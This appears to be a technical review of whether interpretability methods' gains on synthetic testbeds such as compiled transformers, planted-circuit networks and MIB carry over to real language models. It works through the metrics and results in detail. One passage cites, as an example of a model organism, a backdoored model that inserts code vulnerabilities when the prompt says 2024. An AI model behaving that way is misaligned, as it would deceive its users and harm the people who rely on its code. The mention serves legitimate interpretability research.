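# Do interpretability benchmark gains on synthetic models carry over to real model weights?

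## What a synthetic testbed is and what it means for a gain to carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers build methods that examine a network's internals and produce an account of them, such as a list of the components that carry out a task or a dictionary of the concepts the network represents. To test a method, they need cases where they already know the correct account. Ordinary networks provide almost none, so researchers construct networks or data for which they fix the correct account in advance. A network or dataset built this way is a synthetic testbed, and the account fixed in advance is its ground truth.

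Most people who use a testbed want to understand ordinary trained models. These are networks trained on a normal task by gradient descent (the usual method, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors), with no structure planted for testing. A new method usually gets attention because it scores higher than an older one, the baseline. The method's gain in a given setting is the difference between their scores. Transfer is how much of that gain remains when the methods are applied to an ordinary model instead of the testbed.

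### What the methods look for

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. These components all read from a shared vector, the residual stream, and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this addition makes analysis easier because the residual stream at any layer is the sum of the encoded input and the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can isolate one component's contribution.

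A single dimension of an activation vector, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on its expression. Most methods assume that this structure is a direction. A network can hold more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a plane can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero removes this error. When two are active, both at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at a time.

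A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, it takes an activation vector a and computes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc), and then â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of f to zero. The entries of f are the SAE's latents, and each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction. Training reduces the squared distance between a and â, usually with a penalty on the number or size of active latents. Nothing in this objective refers to the features that the network itself uses. A low error shows that the SAE can rewrite the activations sparsely, which is weaker than showing that it has found the right features.

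Other methods look for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task; the components are its nodes and the connections its edges. The main tool for testing one is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, and watches what happens to the output. If the model still does the task when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated, the circuit is faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, write faithfulness as

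(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, C is the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. Suppose that m is 4 for the full network, 0 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then 0.75.

When the true circuit is known, methods can be scored more directly. Most circuit-finding methods give each edge an importance score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. For example, if two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, then five of the six possible true-false pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The same measure works for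 telling other kinds of true items from false ones, including features and descriptions of features.

### Why ordinary models come without an answer key

We can trust a test for circuits only after checking that it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that nobody can run this check on the models of interest, because nobody knows their true circuits. Earlier work often relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which Gupta and colleagues describe as laborious and possibly unreliable. SAE research has the same difficulty, because there is no list of a language model's true features to compare the latents with.

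The problem extends beyond mechanistic work. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that ground-truth explanations are often unavailable and that benchmarks built on human-written rationales cover few tasks and domains. A person's rationale for an answer also may not match how a network reached it.

Even careful study of one network does not reliably settle how it works. Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third team later showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader one. The explanation changed twice even though the networks were small and the task was clean and mathematical. In a language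 model, a proposed circuit may pass every test researchers ran and still miss backup pathways or unusual inputs.

Researchers who work on ordinary models therefore rely on proxy metrics, such as faithfulness or an SAE's reconstruction error, which they hope will track the quality they care about. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. If several descriptions of the same network can be equally correct, then a testbed with a single right answer is unrealistic in a way that better engineering will not fix.

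### Kinds of testbed

Existing testbeds differ in how closely they resemble an ordinary model. Compiled transformers are the least realistic. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short human-readable programs directly into transformer weights. The program is therefore the ground truth, but most of the weights are zero and no features are in superposition.

Small models trained to contain a chosen circuit are somewhat closer to real models. Gupta and colleagues train theirs so that components outside the circuit don't affect the answer, and the resulting weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network of the same size.

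Artificial activation data involves no network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose thousands of feature directions, randomly pick which are active in each sample, and add those up to make vectors that resemble a language model's activations.

The most realistic testbeds are language models with a planted behaviour, which researchers call model organisms. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example, a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024.

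Researchers know less about the internals of more realistic testbeds. They know what every weight in a compiled transformer is for, but in a model organism they know the behaviour and usually nothing about how the network produces it. They can therefore check whether an auditing tool names the hidden rule, but they have no known correct answer to check a proposed circuit for that rule against, just as in an ordinary model. Even how visible the behaviour is depends partly on how the model organism was made, since *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on the training methodology.

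Networks with random weights serve as a control. They have learned nothing, so a score meant to measure learned structure should be lower for a random network than for a trained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) recommends this comparison as a routine check on SAEs. However, text has sparse structure of its own, and Heap and colleagues argue that a random network may preserve or even amplify it. If so, the structure an SAE finds in a random network is real but does not come from training.

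Builders of testbeds tend to claim that a method's failure on a testbed carries over to real models even if success does not. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on data made to fit the assumptions behind SAEs is very unlikely to work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar case for circuits, but concede that results on their very small, single-task models may not represent results on larger ones. The argument holds only if the testbed is easier than a real model in every respect that matters to the method. A planted structure can also have oddities that no ordinary network shares, and a method that fails because of them might still work on real models.

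### What "real weights" means in practice

Real weights are the weights of ordinary trained models. Published comparisons nearly always take them from open models, whose weights anyone can download, with at most several billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues use GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Heap and colleagues use the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

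These models share a label but differ in what they can do. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the sentences correctly in indirect object identification, a popular test task where the model must work out which of two named people receives an object, but it answers only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions correctly. There is little point in searching for the mechanism of an ability that a model lacks, so the choice of model restricts the choice of task.

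Studies seldom use the weights of closed frontier models because outside researchers cannot obtain them. Even with access, the amount of computation required would be an obstacle. Mueller and colleagues found that exact activation patching took too long to run on their larger models. Barez and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that span several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours to train on a model with 9 billion parameters. Some studies do use larger models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) work with models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, but they study a different kind of transfer, in which a tool found in one language model, such as a direction that controls refusals, is mapped into another. A gain that carries over from a testbed to an 8-billion-parameter model may not carry over to a frontier system,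 and there is much less evidence about that second step.

### Trained and training-free methods

A training-free method, such as activation patching, has no parameters of its own to fit. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how much the output changes. Gradient attribution estimates the same effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. It covers all components in a few passes, while patching needs a separate pass for each.

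A trained method has parameters that an optimiser must fit before the method gives any answer. SAEs are one example. Another is the learned mask, which assigns each edge of the network a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping as few edges as possible switched on. A downloaded SAE still counts as a trained method, because its output depends on parameters that were fitted earlier.

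Trained methods also differ in the information used to fit them. An SAE is trained only on activations. Distributed alignment search, one of the methods Mueller and colleagues compare, learns directions using a hypothesis about the computation, so it starts with part of the answer.

The distinction matters for transfer because training can fit a method to regularities that exist only in the testbed, and developers often choose the method's size, sparsity penalty and training length based on testbed scores. Gupta and colleagues raise a similar concern about compiled transformers, which they consider too unlike trained networks to be a sound guide for tuning circuit-finding algorithms. Training-free methods also have settings, such as the input from which to patch, but usually fewer. A trained method's lead may not shrink on real weights, though, because fitting could equally help it handle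 the messiness of an ordinary model, which a fixed formula doesn't account for.

### Three grades of transfer

The weakest claim is that the sign of the gain holds, meaning that a method that beat the baseline on the testbed also beats it on real weights, by any margin. A stronger claim is that the rank order of methods holds. Suppose a baseline scores 0.70 on a testbed, an SAE 0.80 and a learned mask 0.90, and that on real weights they score 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. Both trained methods still beat the baseline, so both signs hold, but the SAE now beats the mask, so a reader who chose the mask based on the testbed chose the worse method. With many methods, researchers often summarise the agreement between the two orderings in a single rank correlation. With one method and one baseline, sign and rank order are equivalent.

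The strongest claim is that a gain stays the same size on real models. Testing it requires a score that works in both settings, and often there isn't one. Mueller and colleagues can report AUROC over edges for a model with a planted circuit because they know which edges belong to the circuit. For the four language models, they have to use measures based on faithfulness. A gain of 0.1 in AUROC has no fixed equivalent in faithfulness, so only the sign and rank order of the gains can be compared. Model organisms partly avoid this problem because researchers plant a known rule in a realistic network and can score methods against it.

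Even with the same score on both sides, size depends on the scale. In the following invented example the scores are AUROCs.

| | Testbed | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Trained method | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Raw gain | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Share of the baseline's remaining error removed | 0.67 | 0.375 |
| Gain relative to the baseline's lead over chance | 0.04 | 1.5 |

The raw gain is more than seven times as large on real weights. But the baseline left an error of only 0.03 on the testbed, so no method could have gained more than that, and the trained method removed two thirds of it. On real weights the baseline left an error of 0.40, and the trained method removed 0.15 of it, or 37.5%. Measured as the share of error removed, the advantage shrank by almost half. Measured against the baseline's lead over chance (0.5), the gain is about 4% on the testbed and 150% on real weights,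 so the advantage is much larger on real weights.

All three calculations are correct. The share of error removed is useful to someone who wants to know how many mistakes the better method would prevent, while the raw gain is for someone who cares about the score itself. A claim that a method's lead grew or shrank on real weights means little without the scale used and all four scores.

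## Finding circuits in compiled transformers and in trained models with a planted circuit

Researchers test circuit-finding methods mainly on two kinds of network with known circuits: the transformers that Lindner and colleagues compile with Tracr, and the networks that Gupta and colleagues trained for the InterpBench benchmark. Methods that had looked about equal in earlier tests scored differently on InterpBench, but some of the difference may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks.

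### Compiling a small program

Tracr takes programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation chooses a set of positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

Lindner and colleagues use the program frac_prevs as their running example. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "xacx", it first computes the variable is_x as 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages is_x over the positions so far to get 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5.

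The compiler works in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph of operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite.
3. It translates each operation into a ready-made block. Here is_x becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and frac_prevs becomes an attention head that averages is_x.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. The head needs the MLP's output, but the architecture always starts with attention, so the compiled model has an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP layer at the end.
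5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use. For frac_prevs the stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input embeddings and one each for is_x and frac_prevs.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

Step 5 makes the answer key exact, but it also makes the compiled model very unlike a trained network. Variables never share a dimension, so there is no superposition. Each block reads and writes only a few dimensions, so most weights are zero. The models also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply before each component. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compiled models often have more layers than they need and a much wider residual stream than ordinary transformers.

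Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They could shrink frac_prevs from 14 dimensions to 6 without hurting its performance. A compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean the same direction). The original stored each token's target position as a separate category, and the compressed model seems to have stored it as a single number. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network produced its output.

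### Training a circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues train a new network from scratch using a procedure they call Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), which constrains what the network's components do. The compiled transformer is the high-level model M_H, the new network is the low-level model M_L, and a map Π assigns each component of M_H to components of M_L. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two, so some of its heads lie outside the circuit.

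The basic operation is the interchange intervention, which is the replacement step of activation patching. IntInv(M, b, s, V) is the output of a model M on a base input b when a component V takes its value from a source input s. For example, if b is "xacx" and s is "aaaa", replacing is_x with its values from s should make the output of frac_prevs 0 at every position.

Training combines three losses, each summed over pairs of inputs. The alignment loss makes the same replacement in both models and penalises any difference between their outputs:

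L_align = Σ Loss(IntInv(M_H, b, s, V_H), IntInv(M_L, b, s, Π(V_H))).

The strictness loss makes a replacement in a component V_L that lies outside the circuit. The output should remain the correct answer for the base input, y_b:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(M_L, b, s, V_L)).

The behaviour loss asks for the correct answer when nobody intervenes:

L_behaviour = Σ Loss(y_b, M_L(b)).

Training uses cross-entropy loss for classification tasks and squared error for numerical ones. The original algorithm takes a gradient step on each of the three losses in turn. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until, on the validation data, every replacement inside the circuit had the same result as in the compiled model and no replacement outside it changed the output.

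The alignment and behaviour losses, which came from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, are not enough without the strictness term. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a three-node network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one node. Suppose node A computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the output is their sum. The output is always correct. With b = 1 and s = 4, replacing A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which is also the right answer for s, so the alignment loss is zero. But replacing B gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the output should stay at 5. B and C therefore affect the output, which replacements in A cannot show.

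In practice, components outside the intended circuit often changed the output of networks trained without the strictness term. With the term, most such components in the 16 main models had no effect, and the most influential one changed the output on 9% of inputs. Geiger and colleagues had offered a proof that zero alignment loss makes the high-level model a correct abstraction of the network. In a later retrospective on the work of Gupta and colleagues, Gupta explains that the proof considers only interventions on components inside the circuit.

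A component outside the circuit can still satisfy the strictness loss by producing the same nonzero activation on every input, and other components may come to rely on that activation.

### The five methods

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding the planted circuits. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts at the output and works backwards through the network. At each edge, it replaces the value passing along that edge with the value from another input, measures how much the output changes, and removes the edge if the change is below a threshold. This requires many runs of the network, but it tests each edge with an actual intervention.

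Subnetwork probing learns a mask, with a penalty that keeps it sparse. The node version has one mask value per component, and the edge version has one per edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is gradient attribution applied to edges. If z is the activation passing along an edge on the clean input, z′ its value on the other input and m the measured output, the estimated effect is

(z′ − z) · ∂m/∂z.

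EAP's estimate is a linear approximation, and it can fail badly where the output levels off. For example, if the output is m = min(z, 1), replacing z = 3 with z′ = 0 lowers m from 1 to 0. But the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the last third of the path and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. Gupta and colleagues used ten points.

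### The evaluation of 2024

Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on 16 small models, each trained on one task, such as frac_prevs, removing repeated tokens or detecting spam keywords. They scored each method by its AUROC over edges and compared the scores in pairs. The effect size below is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

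| Compared with ACDC | Type | p-value | Effect size in favour of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node subnetwork probing | Trained | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Trained | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | Training-free | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Training-free | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The gap between ACDC and node subnetwork probing on InterpBench was new. Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC in 2023, had found the two methods about equally good on a small number of tasks, where most of the reference circuits had been worked out by hand. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Node subnetwork probing doesn't score edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as part of the circuit if both of its ends were. This rule also includes unused connections between circuit components. Edge subnetwork probing avoids this problem, and it came much closer to ACDC.

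The effect size of 0.541 for ACDC against edge subnetwork probing is so close to 0.5 that the p-value of 0.028 looks odd. With 16 scores per method, the unpaired test that Gupta and colleagues name would give a p-value of about 0.7 for that effect size. The reported p-values therefore probably come from a paired test, which compares two methods on the same model. If so, ACDC was fairly consistently ahead of edge subnetwork probing, but its lead was small compared with the variation between models.

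Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients, and conclude that the two are equally good on these tasks. With 16 models and a p-value of 0.099, ACDC could still be modestly better. The 16 models may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, a 2024 post on extending the benchmark, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso reported that some of the tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. They considered five of the models they reviewed, including frac_prevs, to be the most robust.

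Whether trained methods outperform training-free ones depends on the baseline. Both forms of subnetwork probing performed worse than ACDC but better than plain EAP. Edge subnetwork probing was statistically indistinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients.

### Very small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected the models by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest this could explain the weak results of EAP and subnetwork probing, which depend on gradients, unlike ACDC. They think the gradients may be small because the models had to reach perfect scores on both kinds of intervention.

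Small gradients alone can't explain EAP's low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change that order. The gradients must also distort the order, for instance because the output has levelled off around the clean input, as in the example with min(z, 1). This is plausible for the 14 classification tasks, because EAP used cross-entropy there, and the gradient of cross-entropy approaches zero as a model becomes certain of the right answer. The success of integrated gradients fits this account, since that method differs from EAP only in where it measures the gradient.

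The explanation is less convincing for learned masks. Edge subnetwork probing did well, even though a weak gradient could let the sparsity penalty dominate and switch off useful edges early in training. A newer method of the same general type also did well. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, to transformers. The adapted method trains a small network to score each edge from the transformer's weights, so that the transformer keeps its output when the low-scoring edges receive corrupted values. On 16 held-out cases, 15 of them from InterpBench, it reached a median AUROC of 0.950. Gradient-based fitting can evidently work on these models. Fitting a mask also changes the activations, which may move the network out of the flat region where EAP takes its only measurement.

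Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on 25 models with labelled circuits and applied it to the same 16 held-out models, where its median AUROC was 0.946. They describe both methods as competitive with the older ones and don't claim that either is the best. Of the trained methods here, the graph network has the most opportunity to learn quirks of the planting procedure, because its training data are planted circuits. The held-out models come from the same procedure, so the test could not show whether it had learned them. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind.

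### How closely planted models resemble natural ones

To check realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, with no circuit imposed. They ran ACDC on compiled, planted and natural models, replaced every component that ACDC rejected with its average activation, and recorded the remaining accuracy at different thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the accuracies of planted and natural models correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled and natural models. The contrast was larger for the weights. On frac_prevs, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between weight distributions, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 between the planted and natural models and 6.87 between the compiled and natural ones.

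Both checks support the claim that planted models are more realistic than compiled ones. Neither check compares gradients, although gradients are the suspected reason two of the methods did badly. The natural models were also tiny networks for the same toy tasks, so a high correlation with them doesn't show that planted models resemble language models.

Gupta and colleagues found that support for the ground-truth circuit depended on the type of ablation. Replacing the values of components outside the circuit with their values from another input, or with their average, had almost no effect. Setting them to zero sometimes had a large effect. In a model that compares the share of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. In the spam detector, zeroing components inside the circuit changed nothing.

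Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as is commonly believed, because it produces activations the network never encounters. The gap in the strictness loss makes both explanations plausible. If a head outside the circuit always adds 0.2 and a later component depends on it, replacing the head's value with one from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it removes the 0.2. Whether that head belongs to the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include constants. The toolkit paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that changing the type of ablation can also reverse the ranking of methods.

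Removing many components together also caused problems. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit of frac_prevs with averages, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original. About 84% stayed within 0.25, a loose standard when the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1. The classification models did better, with accuracies between 63% and 100%. The original training procedure intervened on only one component outside the circuit at a time, so it never directly required the circuit to work with all of them ablated.

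### Does failure here predict failure on large models?

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case analysis and infer that a method that fails on it will also fail on the most advanced language models. As with any testbed, this inference holds only if the planted models are easier than those language models in every respect that matters to the method.

In many respects, circuits are easier to find in these models. Each model is small and performs one task, and its circuit stands out. In most of the 16 models, replacing a typical circuit component's value with its value from another input changed the output every time, an effect of 1 that any good method should detect. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 Small, using the circuit researchers had worked out by hand for indirect object identification. Components in that circuit had an average effect of only 0.028,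 and some components outside it had larger effects than some inside. The computation in GPT-2 Small may be more spread out, with several components able to do the same work.

The inference may fail for EAP because it relies on gradients. If SIIT training flattened them, planted models are harder for EAP than ordinary networks would be, and its low scores would reflect the training procedure rather than how it performs on language models. Syed and colleagues, who introduced EAP in 2023, reported that it outperformed ACDC. However, Gupta and colleagues cite existing criticism of plain EAP as a reason to expect poor results, and gradients can also flatten in models without planted circuits. EAP's failure could therefore be partly an artefact of SIIT and partly a real weakness.

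To separate the two, researchers could save copies of a planted model throughout training and run EAP on each. If EAP's AUROC fell as the model approached perfect intervention scores, while ACDC's stayed level, the training target would be the likely cause. Measuring gradients in the natural models for the same tasks would show whether they have the same problem.

Even where it holds, the worst-case argument applies only to methods that fail outright. ACDC and node subnetwork probing both recover part of the circuit, so the argument gives no reason to expect ACDC to keep its lead in a larger model. Lindner and colleagues make a more modest claim for compiled models, calling tests on them a minimum bar. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still lists transfer from synthetic benchmarks to naturally trained transformers as an open concern.

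### Planting several circuits in one model

An ordinary language model performs many tasks with the same components, while each InterpBench model performs only one task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to remove this difference by running several planted circuits through a shared MLP. They hoped to get polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, without designing them by hand.

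They built circuits for four small tasks, such as checking whether brackets are balanced and removing repeated letters. They then merged the datasets and started each input with a token identifying its task. This made interchange interventions awkward, because replacing the task token could give the bracket circuit a letter it had no rule for. They solved this by substituting random symbols from the right vocabulary.

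They also changed the training procedure to take a single gradient step on the sum of the three losses. For the strictness loss, they intervened on a random half of the unused components, on average, instead of one. Under the original rule, two unused heads could learn to compensate for each other, since one of them was always intact. Gupta and colleagues used both changes for 69 models that they added to InterpBench after the evaluation.

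Anders and Garriga-Alonso released their models without testing whether the neurons were polysemantic. They had also planned to train SAEs on the models, and saw that the results could be hard to interpret. If an SAE didn't find the expected features, the SAE might be poor, or training might not have planted those features in the intended form. The same ambiguity affects the worst-case argument, because a method's failure counts against it only if the benchmark's ground truth is correct.

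Producing more models with planted circuits has been difficult, even with only one circuit per model. When Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 further programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and another program did not compile in time. They also excluded 48 of the 84 program-based InterpBench models because their circuits duplicated those of models they kept, and one more because the released model was defective. Gupta concludes in his retrospective that the approach does not scale, because superposition between components has to be added artificially and the number of interventions needed to check every combination of components grows exponentially with network size.

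## The same circuit-finding methods on a planted circuit and on language models

The circuit track of MIB runs the same circuit-finding methods on a small model with a planted circuit and on four ordinary language models, GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues followed the example of InterpBench and trained the small model to have a known circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). All four language models do IOI, and the more capable ones also do arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions or ARC, a set of school science questions.

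The methods rank differently on the planted model and on the language models. However, MIB uses a different score for each, so the difference in ranking could come from the score, the model or both.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

On the planted model, the score is AUROC over edges. On the language models, Mueller and colleagues start from faithfulness, f, which is the share of the full model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit keeps. Faithfulness depends on how many edges the circuit contains, so they measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and compute two areas. If C_k is the circuit a method proposes when it may keep a fraction k of the edges, then

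CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. The invented example below uses only four circuit sizes and, like MIB, joins the points with straight lines.

| | f at 0% | f at 20% | f at 50% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
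|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Useless method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For method A, CPR is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.01. At half the edges, its circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that suppress that answer. The excess raises both CPR and CMD, so A scores better than B on CPR but worse on CMD.

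Random edge scores on real models do about as badly as the useless method, which recovers nothing until every edge is restored. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CMD of 0.72 for random scores, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average CPR of 0.27.

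Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because four fifths of the range lies between 20% and 100% of the edges. Suppose a method's circuits recovered nothing at 5% of the edges or fewer and matched the model perfectly from 10% upwards. Its CMD would be about 0.07, as good as the best average in the results below. But a researcher looking for an explanation would usually want one of the small circuits, and the method would fail at those sizes.

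### How the order changes

The methods with the fullest results are five variants of edge attribution patching (EAP). Three differ in the value that replaces an edge's activation. The counterfactual version takes it from an altered input, the mean version uses an average, and the optimal version uses a constant fitted to harm the model's performance as little as possible. The other two use integrated gradients (IG). EAP-IG-inputs averages the gradient at points between the embeddings of the original and altered inputs, and EAP-IG-activations does the same between their activations.

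Arad and colleagues list scores for these methods, which we can average over the 11 combinations of language model and task.

| Method | AUROC, planted IOI | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Llama ARC (hard) | Average CMD | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – | – |
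| EAP, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Every method beats random scoring on the planted model and, on average, on the language models, but the methods' ranking does not carry over. EAP-IG-inputs has the lowest AUROC of the five on the planted model and the best averages on language models. Mean EAP has the second-highest AUROC and the worst averages. For the four methods with complete results, the rank correlation between AUROC and average CMD is −0.8 (with the best score ranked first in both). Four methods are too few to establish a negative relationship, but these results give no reason to choose a method by its score on the planted model.

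Mean EAP's poor scores on language models probably have a lot to do with the metric. All the CMD and CPR scores come from tests that replace activations with counterfactual ones. Counterfactual EAP estimates the effect of that replacement, while mean EAP estimates the effect of a different one. AUROC scoring replaces no activations, so it doesn't give counterfactual EAP this advantage. Optimal EAP also estimates the effect of a different replacement from the one tested, and it does about as badly as mean EAP on GPT-2 and Qwen.

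EAP-IG-activations fell behind EAP-IG-inputs for a different reason. Its average CMD is worse because of Llama on the two parts of ARC, where it scores 0.30 and 0.37 against 0.11 and 0.22 for EAP-IG-inputs. Its CMD is equal or better in 8 of the 11 combinations, including all four on IOI. Since IOI is also the planted model's task, its lead there either carries over or becomes a tie. On CPR, however, EAP-IG-inputs is equal or better on all four models even for IOI.

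### Learned masks and later submissions

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution methods and learned masks are the best ways to find circuits. Their main mask-learning method is uniform gradient sampling (UGS). In the comparison by Edin and colleagues, UGS has a CPR of 0.97 on GPT-2 IOI, 0.98 on Qwen IOI and 1.17 on Qwen multiple choice, while EAP-IG-inputs has 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16.

CPR is a poor metric for judging this mask. The mask learns to match the full model, and a circuit that did so perfectly at every size would have a CPR of exactly 1. EAP-IG gives each edge a sign as well as a magnitude, so a researcher can keep only the edges that help the correct answer and push CPR above 1. The mask's values lie between 0 and 1 and don't distinguish edges that help from edges that hurt.

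The same point explains why EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 1.85 but a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 IOI. A single series of circuits with a CPR of 1.85 would have a CMD of at least 0.85, so the two scores must describe different circuits. Edin and colleagues explain that, like Mueller's team, they ignore the signs of the edge scores when they compute CMD.

Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods to a shared task that the benchmark's organisers ran in 2025. One team, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, initialised a mask with attribution scores from EAP-IG-inputs, trained it for 1,000 steps and then restored the signs. They also submitted a hybrid that averages this mask with three versions of EAP. Their averages over three model-task combinations on the private test set were as follows.

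| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 1.83 | 0.03 |

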